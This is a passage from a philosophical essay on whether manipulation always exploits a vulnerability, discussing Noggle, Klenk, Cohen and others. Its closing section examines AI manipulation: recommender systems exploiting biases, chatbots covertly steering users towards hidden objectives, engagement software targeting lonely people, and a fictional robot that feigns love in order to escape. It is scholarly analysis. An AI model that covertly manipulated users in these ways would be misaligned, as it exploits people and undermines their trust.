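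Werner replies that Noggle's account doesn't give even a conscientious person enough guidance. She must be true to her own ideals and also judge what is ideal for the other person, and these demands can conflict. If she asks what she would want in the other person's place while keeping her own values, she may learn little about what is good for someone with different needs and commitments. If she imagines having all of the other person's values, she is no longer relying on her own ideals. Werner argues that settling how far she should identify with the other person requires saying something about what is really good for that person, which Noggle avoids doing.

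Werner directs these arguments at Noggle. He says Klenk's account at least has the advantage of stating a norm that applies directly to the interaction between two people. An influencer can ask herself whether she chose her words because they would help the other person see a reason, which is easier than working out his ideal state of mind. Klenk's account can also deal with the case of Egon, who thinks other people are in an ideal state whenever they suit him. Egon normally doesn't care whether he reveals reasons to them, so on that account he manipulates them. When he is honest with somebody in a moment of kindness, he is plausibly trying to show her how things are, so he doesn't manipulate her.

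People who sincerely hold terrible opinions are still a problem for Klenk's account. In one version of Werner's story about the racist principal, the principal believes his arrogance is an authentic sign of his group's superiority, and so a valid reason for the student to be afraid. He might then choose his condescending tone to reveal this supposed reason to her. Klenk could reply that no such reason exists, but the principal does care whether his method reveals reasons, even though he is badly mistaken about whether it does. To count him as a manipulator, Klenk would have to judge him partly by what reasons the student really has, and the account would no longer depend only on the influencer's attitude.

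The principal's case poses no special difficulty for the exploitation view. He means to deepen the student's insecurities, and it does not matter whether he considers them healthy.

Klenk's account also doesn't remove the difficulty of knowing one's motives. If Joan examined her own, she would find only generosity. For other people's motives, Klenk suggests asking what they would have done in different circumstances. By this test, reminders from the meditation app Headspace are manipulative if its designers would have sent them simply to keep people using the app, even if the reminders gave users no reason to meditate. The question is sensible, but outsiders may have little evidence about what the designers would have done, and in 2024 Klenk still listed putting the test into practice among the account's open problems.

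Klenk defines manipulative action and treats what it is for someone to be manipulated as a separate question. This is his answer to another possible objection, that we cannot determine whether manipulation has occurred without looking at the target. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) takes up the separate question and argues that an injustice explains manipulated behaviour, and that this injustice need not involve anyone's intention. If he is right, neither manipulative action nor being manipulated requires the deliberate exploitation of a weakness.

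### Keeping Tonya away from her partner

The last condition of the exploitation view is that manipulators serve their own ends. But paternalistic manipulation is meant to benefit the target. In Noggle's example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided, freely and for good reasons, to leave an abusive partner, but she is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her.

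Noggle doesn't specify the tactic, but one of Irving's usual tactics would fit. Suppose Irving, who wants nothing for himself, tells Tonya that her friends will lose all respect for her if she returns. He is exaggerating, and the tactic works because she dreads their disapproval.

Irving's tactic seems to be manipulation, though one could object that he is supporting a decision Tonya made for herself. Suppose her former partner tells her, with the same exaggeration, that her friends despise her for leaving. Everyone would call that manipulation, and he plays on the same dread. Irving's better purpose may justify what he does, but it is hard to see how it changes the kind of influence he uses. Noggle also observes that it would have been better for Irving to find another way of helping, which suggests that there is a reason against his tactic even though he was probably right to use it. Someone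 who thinks manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy can explain this by saying that Irving temporarily undermines Tonya's autonomy but protects it in the long run.

It is simpler to say that Irving manipulates Tonya without serving himself, just as a nudge can be manipulative even though it benefits the people nudged. Baron also recognises paternalistic manipulativeness. In a passage Werner quotes, she describes it as a kind of arrogance, where the manipulator presumes to know another person's "needs, priorities, and weaknesses" better than that person does.

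Baron's description suggests that the exploitation view can drop the self-interest condition and keep the rest. Paternalistic manipulators often act because they think someone is weak. Irving believes that Tonya's resolve may fail, and he uses her fear of disapproval to strengthen it. He may therefore meet every condition except the one about his own benefit. We can still call this exploitation if "exploit" just means "use", though it is much less natural to say that Irving takes unfair advantage of Tonya.

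Self-interested influence also need not be manipulative. Klenk points out that we can want people to do something just because it is good for us, and still influence them without manipulation by helping them see their own reasons for it. Asking a neighbour for a lift to the airport is a simple example.

### Whose end is it?

Renzo tries to keep the condition by reinterpreting it. He agrees that a paternalistic manipulator may be pursuing the target's happiness. But he says that in manipulating you for your own good, "I am still imposing my end on you", because the manipulator does not treat the target as free to choose whether and how to pursue their own ends. The manipulator's end is to ensure that the target's goal is met. On this view, Irving's end is to make sure that Tonya stays away from her partner, as she wants to, and he uses her to achieve it.

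If this means only that Irving acts for an end he has adopted, the same is true of every intentional act, including Rick's request for a donation. Since Rick meets this condition too, it can't help explain what manipulation is. It would still be a necessary condition, but only in the uninteresting way that having a target is.

Renzo's word "imposing" suggests a more substantial condition. Rick wants Valerie to donate but leaves the decision to her, and if she hears his reasons and refuses, he has to accept it. Irving does not leave the decision to Tonya in the same way. On this reading, not every intentional act meets the condition, because persuasion does not normally impose an end on anybody.

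But the condition no longer has much to do with whom the influence serves, since selfish and generous people alike can impose their ends on others or refrain from doing so. It also doesn't distinguish manipulation from coercion, since Cody imposes an end on Valerie when he threatens her life. Renzo can distinguish the two with the rest of his account, on which the manipulator turns the target's ability to respond to reasons against itself.

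Imposition also fits some paternalistic cases better than others. In another of Noggle's examples, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that eventually gives her more career options and makes her better at reflecting on her own choices. If the student did not want to take the class, the teacher clearly imposes an end on her. Tonya, by contrast, had already chosen to leave, so Renzo has to say that Irving imposes on her the end of making sure she keeps to her own decision.

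Suppose Tonya had asked Irving, on the day she left, to use any trick he liked if she ever wavered. Months later she does waver, and he exaggerates what her friends will think. It still seems natural to say that he manipulates her, though with her permission. Renzo could answer that Irving imposes an end on Tonya as she is now, since she no longer wants his help. That may be right if she has changed her mind. But if she is only tempted, and would renew the request if he reminded her of it, it is hard to find any end he imposes on her.

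## What counts as a vulnerability, and whether one is always exploited

When Irving exaggerates what Tonya's friends will think, he may not impose an end on her, but he uses her dread of their disapproval. A defender of the exploitation view can therefore give up the claim that manipulators serve their own interests, soften the claim that they act deliberately, and still hold that manipulation always uses a vulnerability. Whether it does depends on what counts as a vulnerability.

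### Three readings

People who write about manipulation use "vulnerability" in at least three ways:

- On the broad reading, a vulnerability is any feature of a person through which someone else can influence what she believes, feels or does.
- On the narrow reading, it is a weakness, lasting or momentary, that most adults lack.
- On the normative reading, it is a disposition to decide in ways that the person herself would reject on reflection.

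On the broad reading, Tonya's dread is a vulnerability because it gives Irving a way to influence her. On the narrow reading, it is a vulnerability only if she fears disapproval more than most adults do. On the normative reading, it is a vulnerability if, after thinking it over calmly, she would not want her friends' opinion to decide whom she lives with.

Authors seldom say which reading they intend. Werner writes of "the vulnerabilities of human agency", which suggests something all humans share. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023), a legal paper on interfaces that steer consumers, gives cognitive biases as an example of what manipulators exploit, and most people have those too. Zard (2024), in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, treats vulnerability as layered, so that everyone has ordinary vulnerability and some people also have heightened or extreme vulnerability.

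*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which offers a taxonomy of manipulation in conversations between people and language models, uses two readings of vulnerability. It lists exploiting vulnerabilities as a feature of manipulation, and counts emotions, social norms and limits of attention among them. This is close to the broad reading, because these presumably affect nearly everybody. It also lists the user's vulnerability separately, as something that makes manipulation more serious, which makes sense only if some users are vulnerable and others aren't.

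### The dilemma

On the broad reading, the exploitation view is true but uninformative. Rick, the charity worker, can get a donation from Valerie only because she cares about people in need and responds to reasons. He can influence her through these features, so they are vulnerabilities in the broad sense. He uses them deliberately for his charity's ends, so he meets all four conditions of the exploitation view even though he doesn't manipulate her.

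Innocent influence that involves no argument also counts as exploiting a vulnerability on the broad reading. Cohen mentions smiling at a clerk and giving a colleague an encouraging pat on the shoulder at a difficult moment. Neither would work on someone indifferent to friendliness. The exploitation view doesn't imply that people who do these things are manipulators, because it gives only a necessary condition for manipulation. But a condition that every successful influence meets can't help distinguish manipulation from other influence.

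A defender could count any susceptibility as a vulnerability and read "exploit" as "take unfair advantage of". This excludes Rick, who doesn't take unfair advantage of Valerie's compassion. But then unfairness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, and vulnerability adds nothing to the distinction. The view would also have trouble again with the terrorist's interrogator.

The narrow reading makes the view informative, and some manipulation fits it very well. In another of Cohen's examples, you know that a woman is so sensitive to flattery that she will go to great lengths to help anyone who flatters her. You need her help, so you compliment her at every opportunity, but only on things you sincerely admire. You tell her nothing false, but you rely on an unusual weakness, and it is natural to explain the manipulation by that weakness.

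However, manipulators do not need unusual weaknesses. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate to get a patient's agreement relies on a framing effect that influences people in general. If this is manipulation, as many critics of nudges believe, the narrow version of the exploitation view is false. So the view appears to be either trivial or mistaken, depending on how broadly "vulnerability" is defined.

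The normative reading can avoid the problems with the other two because it is less inclusive than the broad reading but isn't restricted to unusual people. For each of five cases, the table shows whether the manipulator uses a vulnerability under each of the three readings.

| Case | Broad reading | Narrow reading | Normative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful auditor accepts excellent forged accounts | Yes | No | Apparently not |
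| A teenager nags a parent of ordinary patience | Yes | No | Only if the parent gives in against their own judgment |
| Friends press a teenager to smoke | Yes | Yes, if teenagers are more susceptible than most adults | Usually |
| A surgeon uses a framing effect that moves most people | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone creates self-doubt and then uses it | Yes | Yes, once the doubt exists | Yes, once the doubt exists |

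### Where the normative reading helps

The surgeon's patient is the best case for the normative reading. Hardly anyone, on reflection, would want their decision about an operation to depend on which of two equivalent figures they heard. The disposition to be swayed this way is common, but the patient would still reject it.

The normative reading also separates influences that look similar. Cohen takes an example from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People are more likely to let you go ahead of them in a photocopier queue if you give a reason, and apparently "because I have to make some copies" works as well as a real one, even though everyone in the queue has to make copies. A person who noticed that she had given up her place for this would probably feel foolish, but she might also say that it isn't worth scrutinising people's reasons when they have only five pages. If she says that, she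 endorses her disposition to accept such reasons, and on this reading it is not a vulnerability.

Cohen defends the cafeteria customer on similar grounds. He argues that a customer who takes the salad at eye level is using a sensible default, because nobody can attend to everything and a lunch break is short. If the customer agrees, the manager who arranged the food exploited no vulnerability in the normative sense. One reason to favour the normative reading is that it explains why people object more to steering a patient into surgery than to steering a customer towards salad, even though both rely on widely shared habits of mind.

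Peer pressure is more complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that adolescents who press a friend to smoke usually don't hide what they want, and they needn't cause any false belief. On the narrow reading, whether they exploit a vulnerability depends on whom the friend is compared with. A teenager of average sensitivity may be vulnerable compared with most adults but not compared with the friends pressing him. If a forty-year-old with no special need for approval gives in to the same pressure from colleagues, the colleagues have exploited no vulnerability on the narrow reading.

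On the normative reading, age doesn't matter. If the teenager would be dismayed to think he took up smoking to avoid a few jeers, his friends have used a disposition he would reject. But he might think it over and decide he would rather smoke than be alone. Then he doesn't reject the disposition, unless "on reflection" means reflection by someone wiser than he is. He may still be wrong, and his friends may still have manipulated him.

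Nagging raises the same problem without the complication of a young person's poor judgment. Suppose a teenager nags two equally patient parents for a phone, using the same tactic on both. One buys it while thinking that this is exactly the wrong way to deal with a nagging child. That parent acts akratically, and would on reflection reject the disposition to do so. The other decides that peace and quiet are worth buying the phone, and would say the same a week later. If the teenager manipulated both, the exploitation view fails on the normative reading, because the second parent would not reject the disposition that led to giving in.

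A defender could say that the teenager merely struck a hard bargain with the second parent. This isn't absurd, since he did in effect offer to stop. But then we couldn't say whether the nagging was manipulation until we knew whether the parent later endorsed giving in, and people don't normally wait to find that out before judging.

Cohen makes a more general point that also counts against the defender. He thinks there is "virtue in having the appropriate disposition to be swayable in the appropriate moments". Someone who yielded to pressure only when the arguments required it would be hard to live with, and would miss things that others had noticed but couldn't yet explain. If Cohen is right, people who think carefully about their own swayability will want to keep much of it, which manipulators can then use.

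### When the manipulator makes the weakness

In the encyclopedia's description of negging, Irving first makes Tonya feel bad about herself. He then presents the choice he dislikes as one that will confirm the feeling, or the choice he prefers as one that will relieve it. In this second step he uses a weakness on every reading, because Tonya now feels worse about herself than most adults do and wouldn't want to base her decisions on that feeling.

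At the first stage Irving needs something else to work with, probably the fact that she cares what he thinks of her. Most adults care what the people close to them think, and few would want to stop, because caring also helps them learn from criticism. So Irving may begin with a trait that is a vulnerability only in the broad sense and use it to produce one in the other two senses. If the two stages form a single manipulation, as they do on Barnhill's account, that manipulation exploits a vulnerability by the time it is complete.

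Gaslighting creates a further difficulty for the normative reading in particular. Suppose Irving has convinced Tonya that her memory is unreliable and that she should defer to his. He then asks her to let him handle her money. If she reflects on her readiness to defer, she may well approve of it, because someone with a bad memory ought to rely on someone with a good one. But Irving has already corrupted her reflection by making her distrust her memory.

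The natural fix is to ask what Tonya would reject if Irving had not interfered, and this gives the right answer in her case. But it doesn't help with people whose distorted standards didn't come from a manipulator, like the woman who sincerely believes that she deserves to feel guilty. We could ask what she would reject if she were fully informed and thinking clearly, but the more we idealize her in this way, the less the standard is her own and the closer it comes to the objective ideals that Hanna defends.

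### Does the careful reasoner have a vulnerability?

The auditor is the most difficult case for the exploitation view, because she checks the forged accounts as thoroughly as any competent auditor would.

One reply is that she isn't a victim of manipulation, only of deception. Cohen denies that all deception is manipulation, and gives the example of a man in a foul mood who is waiting to cross the road when a passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market. The man knows it does, but says he has no idea because he wants to avoid a conversation. Cohen observes that this lie requires no understanding of the passer-by and gives him no part in any scheme.

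That seems right, but the fraudster is very different. He has to work out what the auditor will check, in what order, and what would make her suspicious. He needs her approval because it will persuade investors. It would be arbitrary to count Iago's use of the handkerchief as manipulation but not the fraudster's use of invoices, merely because the auditor is less excitable than Othello. Some people would still rather say that he defrauded her than manipulated her.

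If this is manipulation, the defender has to find a vulnerability, which on the normative reading is a disposition the auditor would reject on reflection. When she learns the truth, she will certainly reject her decision, but not necessarily the way she made it. She might resolve to confirm every invoice with the supplier from now on. If she could easily have done that before but skipped it out of laziness, she wasn't as careful as the case supposes. But if confirming every invoice would mean never finishing an audit, she will sensibly carry on as before, knowing that a good enough forger can fool her.

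Robert Goodin's two-part test for manipulation helps show what is wrong with the normative reading. In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, he counts an influence as manipulative if it is deceptive and "contrary to the putative will of those subject to it", that is, contrary to what they presumably want. The fraudster's influence meets both parts, but the auditor presumably objects to his interference. Unlike the normative reading, Goodin's test does not require her to object to anything in herself.

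The defender might describe her disposition more precisely, as a tendency to approve forged accounts whenever the forgery is good enough, and add that she would be delighted to lose it. But this is just her ordinary disposition to trust accounts that pass careful checks, described by the cases in which it leads to a mistake. By hypothesis she can't tell those cases from the others, so she can't give up one disposition and keep the other. If this redescription were allowed, every way of deciding that ever produced a bad result would count as a vulnerability.

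### Is liability to error enough?

The manoeuvre does point to something the auditor certainly has, the capacity to be wrong. The defender could stop looking for a special weakness and say that this capacity is itself a vulnerability. Ordinary language gives this some support. We can call a well-built house vulnerable to a strong enough earthquake without criticising the builder, and in the same way a careful auditor may be vulnerable to a skilful enough forger.

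If we accept this, Noggle's Mistake Account implies a large part of the exploitation view. The steps are as follows:

1. Successful manipulation works by getting the target to make a mistake, as the Mistake Account claims.
2. Nobody can get a person to make a mistake that she isn't liable to make.
3. Successful manipulation therefore works through the target's liability to error.
4. Liability to error is a vulnerability.
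5. Successful manipulation therefore always works through a vulnerability.

The first premise also implies deliberateness, because Noggle's manipulator is trying to cause the mistake. He is counting on the target to go wrong, even if he never thinks of this as a weakness. The only condition that does not follow is that the manipulator serves his own ends. A friend who manipulates a man into seeing a doctor for the man's own good meets every other condition.

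This result considerably narrows the dispute between Noggle and the exploitation view. It also makes Rudinow's separate clause about deception unnecessary, since deceiving someone would be one way of exploiting a vulnerability. It is also less empty than the broad reading. When Rick gives Valerie good reasons to donate and she sees that they are good, he does not rely on her liability to error, even though she is liable to it.

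The drawback is that vulnerability no longer explains anything that the mistake didn't already explain. The fictional Bush's insecurity helps explain why Cheney's flattery worked on him. But the auditor's fallibility tells us almost nothing about why the forged accounts fooled her, since every auditor is fallible, and an informative explanation would have to describe the forgery.

This route also makes the exploitation view depend on the claim that manipulation always causes a mistake. Cohen gives several cases meant to refute that claim. In one, Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D and fears she will choose A, though Gabby doesn't care which. Daphne gives her decent arguments for B. Once Gabby is used to B, C seems reasonable, and after a while so does D. Cohen judges that Daphne has manipulated Gabby, although Gabby reasoned well at every step and ended up with an option she had never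 minded.

The defender can say that Gabby did make a mistake, since she presumably took Daphne's advice to be impartial. Another of Cohen's cases is harder to answer in this way. A beggar has learned to pick his moment, so he follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop before asking the father for money. The father would not have stopped for him in the street. But in the shop his children are watching, and he is about to spend money on chocolates that look frivolous beside the beggar's need. He gives, acting on values he really holds.

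The father does not seem to have got anything wrong. He knows that the man is begging and has a fair idea why the man chose this moment. He wants to set his children an example and would be glad afterwards that he did. So if the beggar manipulates him, the beggar exploits neither a liability to error nor a disposition the father would reject, and only the broad reading of "vulnerability" would still apply.

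But I doubt everyone will agree that the beggar is a manipulator. A charity that collects outside toyshops in December also picks the place and time at which people are most aware of their good fortune, and many would call this good sense. Cohen's wording favours his verdict, since he says that the beggar traps his victim. The case makes it more doubtful that manipulation must involve a mistake, but it can't settle the matter.

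In a third case, you are dithering over two options, although one is plainly better by your own standards. A friend who is afraid you will miss your chance rushes and irritates you until you shout that you will take the better one. Cohen counts this as manipulation without a mistake, but it is less clear that it involves no vulnerability. You would probably not want to make decisions out of irritation, even good ones. If so, the friend is using a disposition you would reject, even though it leads you to a decision you would endorse, and the case fits the normative reading of vulnerability better than the reading based on liability to error.

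No single reading of "vulnerability", then, covers every case the defender needs. The normative reading covers the irritated ditherer but not the auditor, while liability to error covers the auditor but apparently not the ditherer. The defender could join the two readings with "or", but this would invite the same complaint as Rudinow's definition.

### Typical but not required

Some philosophers conclude that exploiting a vulnerability is one of several features that make an influence manipulative, and that none of these features is necessary. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she connects the word with features that include deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness, inhibiting rational deliberation and playing on non-rational impulses. She holds that none of them is sufficient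 and that "no single condition … is even necessary".

On Ackerman's view, we may be unsure which combinations of features are enough for manipulation. A shrewd but honest negotiator who puts no pressure on anyone need not be a manipulator, and neither need a crude bully, but someone who combined the negotiator's shrewdness with the bully's pressure might be. This differs from the ordinary vagueness of a word like "bald", where we know what to measure and are unsure only how much of it matters.

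Cohen develops the idea much further in his book *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept and gives ten criteria for it, one of which is exploiting psychological vulnerability. The more criteria an influence meets, the closer it is to a prototype of manipulation. Many of the criteria come in degrees. The table shows one plausible way of applying them to two of the five test cases.

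| Cohen's criterion | Forged accounts | Nagging for a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of intention | To steer the auditor's judgment | To wear the parent down |
| Intensity of intention | High | High while it lasts |
| Getting into the target's head | Yes, by anticipating her checks | Slightly |
| Exploiting psychological vulnerability | No, unless fallibility counts | Slightly, through ordinary impatience |
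| Bypassing or subverting rational control | No, she reasons well from false material | To some extent |
| Nontransparency | Very high | None |
| Effect on the target | Serious, if she approves a fraud | Minor |
| For the influencer's own sake | Yes | Yes |
| Making the target a pawn in a grand plan | Yes | Hardly |
| Low expectation of such influence | Fairly low | No, parents expect nagging |

By this count, deceiving the auditor is closer to the prototype than nagging the parent, even though only the parent has anything like a psychological vulnerability. Exploiting a vulnerability makes an influence more manipulative, other things being equal, but other features can more than make up for its absence. If Cohen is right, this explains why the exploitation view is so attractive and why it keeps facing counterexamples. Iago's treatment of Othello meets nearly all the criteria, so someone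 who starts from that case can easily take any one of them to be essential.

But the count fits ordinary speech poorly. Many people would readily call the teenager manipulative but would use another word, such as "fraud", for the forger. Cohen could reply that "fraud" is the more specific and more serious charge, just as people call someone a murderer rather than a violent person. The criteria may also deserve unequal weights.

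Cohen does think something unifies the cluster. On his account, to see an influence as manipulation is to see the influencer as operating another person like a mechanism. He calls this "mechanification", and *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (Cohen, 2025) describes treating others as if they were machines as the essence of manipulation. A defender of the exploitation view might argue that operating a machine requires a lever, so perhaps every manipulator needs a vulnerability to use as one.

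The lever metaphor gives no reason to think that manipulators always need a defect to exploit. A machine in good working order has levers, and the fraudster's lever is the auditor's thoroughness, which is not a defect. We could call every lever a vulnerability, but that would return us to the broad reading.

### A concept without a boundary

An obvious objection to a cluster account is that it doesn't specify where manipulation ends. Cohen accepts that influences lie on a continuum with no clear boundary. This may not help someone who wants to know whether the cafeteria manager or the beggar manipulates anyone. A critic could add that the account is suspiciously hard to refute. If a case lacks the vulnerability, a defender can say that other criteria make up for it. If a case meets many criteria but doesn't strike us as manipulation, the defender can say that it met the wrong combination.

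Cohen answers that definitions don't provide the boundary either, and only appear to because we apply them with a prior sense of what manipulation is. In his example, David is keen on a friend of Dina's and knows that the friend may come to a party if Dina does. In one version, Dina asks David whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her that she would meet useful people there. In the other, David knows that Dina is attracted to him, and he approaches her with the same advice. Cohen considers only the second version manipulative.

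David's advice and his hope of seeing the friend are equally good in both versions. The versions differ in who started the conversation and what his invitation is likely to mean to Dina. Cohen argues that we could not have learned from Gorin's definition that these facts matter. We notice that they do because we understand how people deal with one another. In his view, we recognise manipulation by a kind of perception, and that perception determines which combinations of criteria qualify.

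This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a definition would end disagreement about borderline cases, but it is less effective against the complaint that Cohen's account is too safe. Two people who perceive the beggar differently can list the same features and still disagree, and Cohen expects some of these disputes to be legitimate. His second version of the story adds Dina's attraction to David, which a defender of the exploitation view would pick out at once. With a definition that mentioned vulnerability, we would have known to look for it.

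Other philosophers do without a boundary for practical reasons. The encyclopedia quotes Barnhill's suggestion, in a 2022 paper, that for many purposes in applied ethics it is more useful to identify the specific feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. In the surgeon's case, we would ask whether it is acceptable to rely on a framing effect when a patient is deciding about an operation. We can answer that without settling whether the framing effect is a vulnerability, or whether manipulation always exploits one.

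*The Hidden Puppet Master* also takes a practical approach. Its taxonomy includes hiddenness and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but an action doesn't need every feature to count as manipulation. Researchers can therefore classify conversations without first deciding whether Susser and colleagues or their critics are right. This rule allows for manipulation without a vulnerability, but adopting it doesn't show that such manipulation can occur.

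### What ordinary speakers think

It would help to know how people outside philosophy use the word "manipulation" if manipulation is whatever people perceive as manipulation, or even if philosophers just want their definitions to match ordinary use. The study by Muir and colleagues compared techniques of influence, not targets, so it can't show whether people think the same technique is more manipulative when its target is vulnerable.

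*The honesty behind tears*, a study of how people judge emotional crying, comes somewhat closer because it varied the circumstances. Participants rated how manipulative a person seemed, with or without tears, in contexts that the researchers had designed to suggest manipulation or not. Tears raised the average rating from 3.99 to 4.44 in the manipulative contexts and from 3.40 to 3.58 in the others. Crying therefore made a person seem more manipulative to a greater degree when they already appeared to have a motive for it.

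This fits Cohen's claim that people judge features in combination rather than simply adding them up. But it only weakly supports the cluster account, because an exploitation theorist would also expect tears to look worse when someone seems to be using them to get something. Participants also judged whether a person seemed manipulative, which isn't quite the same as judging whether that person manipulated anybody. And the study varied the crying person's situation, not how susceptible anyone was to the tears.

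A more direct test would give people descriptions of the same words, spoken with the same motive, and vary whether the listener is unusually easy to sway. If people called it manipulation only when the listener was unusually easy to sway, that would favour the narrow reading. If they called it manipulation either way but thought it worse with the more susceptible listener, vulnerability would seem to affect how bad manipulation is, not whether it occurs. A similar study could test the normative reading by varying whether the listener, looking back, is content with how she made up her mind.

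## Whether an AI system can exploit anyone

An advertiser who seeks out teenagers at their lowest moments knows that they are vulnerable and hopes to profit from it. A program that learns by trial and error which messages keep people online might send those messages to the same teenagers, although nobody told it to look for unhappy people. Whether the program exploits them depends partly on what counts as a vulnerability and partly on whether software can do anything deliberately or for ends of its own.

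### How AI researchers define manipulation

AI researchers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes it in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so earns it more reward in training. Roughly speaking, it has intent if it reliably acts on that incentive. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them, and harmful if it leaves them worse off.

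Carroll and colleagues do not give vulnerability its own heading, but it appears in their examples. A recommender system, which selects what to show each user, might start people on a long series of videos because those who have already watched for hours tend to keep going, a tendency psychologists call the sunk cost fallacy. Carroll and colleagues treat such biases as one way a system can manipulate people, not as part of what manipulation is.

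They do think manipulation probably has to be covert. Like Susser and colleagues, they argue that open influence is either persuasion or coercion, so Gorin's case of the recovering alcoholic is a problem for their view too.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) is about an interface that points out manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies during the conversation. It describes manipulation in general as influencing people "by exploiting vulnerabilities in how they make judgments", which is close to the exploitation view. But it defines "AI manipulation" as an AI system covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user, and this definition doesn't mention vulnerabilities.

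The two definitions can classify the same case differently. Suppose a bank secretly instructs its chatbot to recommend the bank's own savings account. The account is the best one for a certain customer, and the chatbot persuades her with accurate figures. It has covertly steered her towards a hidden objective, but she has no obvious vulnerability, unless not knowing about the instruction counts as one. As with the calorie articles, counting it would mean every hidden influence exploits a vulnerability.

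The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, also emphasises influencing people without their full awareness. An earlier definition by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2021), which Carroll and colleagues discuss, leaves out intent. It requires the person's response to benefit the AI system, and the influence to bypass rational deliberation, produce a faulty mental state or apply pressure. Kenton and colleagues admit that this definition is broad. It might even cover a story that plays on its readers' emotions.

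Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that the definition of manipulation affects what designers build. If the definition requires manipulation to be hidden, a warning label seems like a complete remedy, even though it doesn't make a subscription any easier to cancel. A definition based on vulnerability would instead encourage designers to find out which users are easily swayed. That information might help protect those users, but it would also be useful to a manipulator.

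### Manipulation without an intention

Most of the philosophical accounts require a manipulator to intend something, if only to get somebody to act. One way to include software is to drop this requirement and count any influence that bypasses people's rational decision-making as manipulative. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a blog post that presents the ideas of the philosopher Jessica Pepp and three co-authors, considers this approach to Instagram's algorithm and then gives a counterexample. Another person's behaviour suddenly fills Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him.

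Pepp and her co-authors are optimistic that they can revise the approach to exclude Daniel's case and still include algorithms. One difference is that the person who affects Daniel would presumably have behaved the same way even if it had not affected him, whereas a recommender system shows people certain posts because similar posts have kept people watching. The system's behaviour depends on its effects even if nobody intended them, and this seems a better reason to call it manipulative than its bypassing anyone's reasoning.

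Nyholm considers an even simpler view in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey hold that a technology has in effect deceived people if they end up with false ideas after interacting with it, whether or not it can intend to deceive. But the outcome alone doesn't seem to be enough for manipulation. A broken clock also gives people a false idea of the time, and nobody would say it manipulates them.

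At the other extreme is the view that machines are only tools, which people can use to manipulate others but which cannot manipulate anyone themselves. Nyholm is sceptical of the strictest version, because he thinks a self-driving car has a kind of agency when it finds its way somewhere. He sees more merit in the milder view that manipulativeness is a vice for which we hold people responsible, and that no current technology can act for moral reasons or bear responsibility for what it does.

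This is a good reason not to blame a recommender system. It is a weaker reason to deny that the system manipulates people, because young children seem to manipulate their parents before anyone can hold them responsible for it. But a child wants something, and it isn't clear that a recommender system does.

Nyholm settles on the looser claims that technologies can relate to people in a "manipulation-like" way and that people and machines can manipulate others as a team. A social robot can show the facial expression of an emotion without feeling it. Similarly, a sex robot that appears to love its user might deceive him and play on his needs without doing everything that a human manipulator does. If Uber's software steers drivers manipulatively, Nyholm would say that the company and the software do this together, even if the software does most of the steering.

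A team's intention is easier to find than an AI system's, but it may not be an intention to exploit anyone. Suppose engineers set a program to increase the time people spend on a site, and it does so by sending late-night notifications to lonely people. The program's behaviour depends on who is lonely, but it may have no aim in the ordinary sense. If none of the engineers knows that loneliness is involved, it would be a stretch to say that the team deliberately exploits it.

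According to Jongepier and Klenk, Pepp and her co-authors also suggest that we might talk as if machines could manipulate us, even if machines can't literally do so. They consider improving the concept of manipulation by asking what purpose it serves. If its purpose is to alert people to influences they should guard against, there is a good reason to apply it to some software. But that wouldn't show that the software exploits anyone, because people should guard against many influences that don't exploit them.

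Klenk's indifference account can apply to software without stretching the word "manipulation", because it requires an influence to have only a function, not an intention behind it. On this account, a recommender system's suggestion of the next video is manipulative if it serves to keep people watching and not to reveal reasons to them. Klenk argues that accounts based on trickery or mistakes miss such manipulation, which emerges from a system's automated behaviour, because they require an intention to mislead.

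The people who use a system may be indifferent too. Klenk mentions tools for automated A/B testing, which compare versions of a web page and install the one that works best. This is what Dana does on the telephone, except that no person picks the winner. A shop owner who only wants more sales may end up with a page that tricks her customers. Klenk says we can regard her as acting manipulatively because she doesn't care how the page influences them.

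A designer's negligence helps us decide whom to blame for an AI system's bad influence, but it is a poor test of whether the system manipulates people. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose two companies release identical chatbots that play on users' fears, and only one company tested its chatbot properly beforehand. The other company was negligent, but it would be odd to say that only its chatbot manipulates people. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for a system's safety even if the system has something like intentions of its own.

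### Victims without a manipulator

In his work on injustice and technology, Klenk starts from the people machines influence, which lets him avoid the question of what machines intend. In the film *Ex Machina*, a robot, Ava, pretends to love an engineer, Caleb, so that he will help her escape, and then leaves him to die. Klenk thinks Caleb is a victim of manipulation whether or not Ava has intentions. He argues that whatever is wrong with Othello's beliefs would still be wrong with them if Iago turned out to be a robot.

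On this account, behaviour counts as manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. If Othello had come to suspect Desdemona because of a bad dream, his suspicion would not be manipulated, because no injustice would explain it. Not every injustice in a person's history is relevant, though. In an example Klenk takes from the philosopher David Enoch, a kidnapper keeps a woman in a cellar with a piano, and she develops a passion for playing it. The kidnapping led to her passion, but she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice, so Klenk doesn't count it as manipulated.

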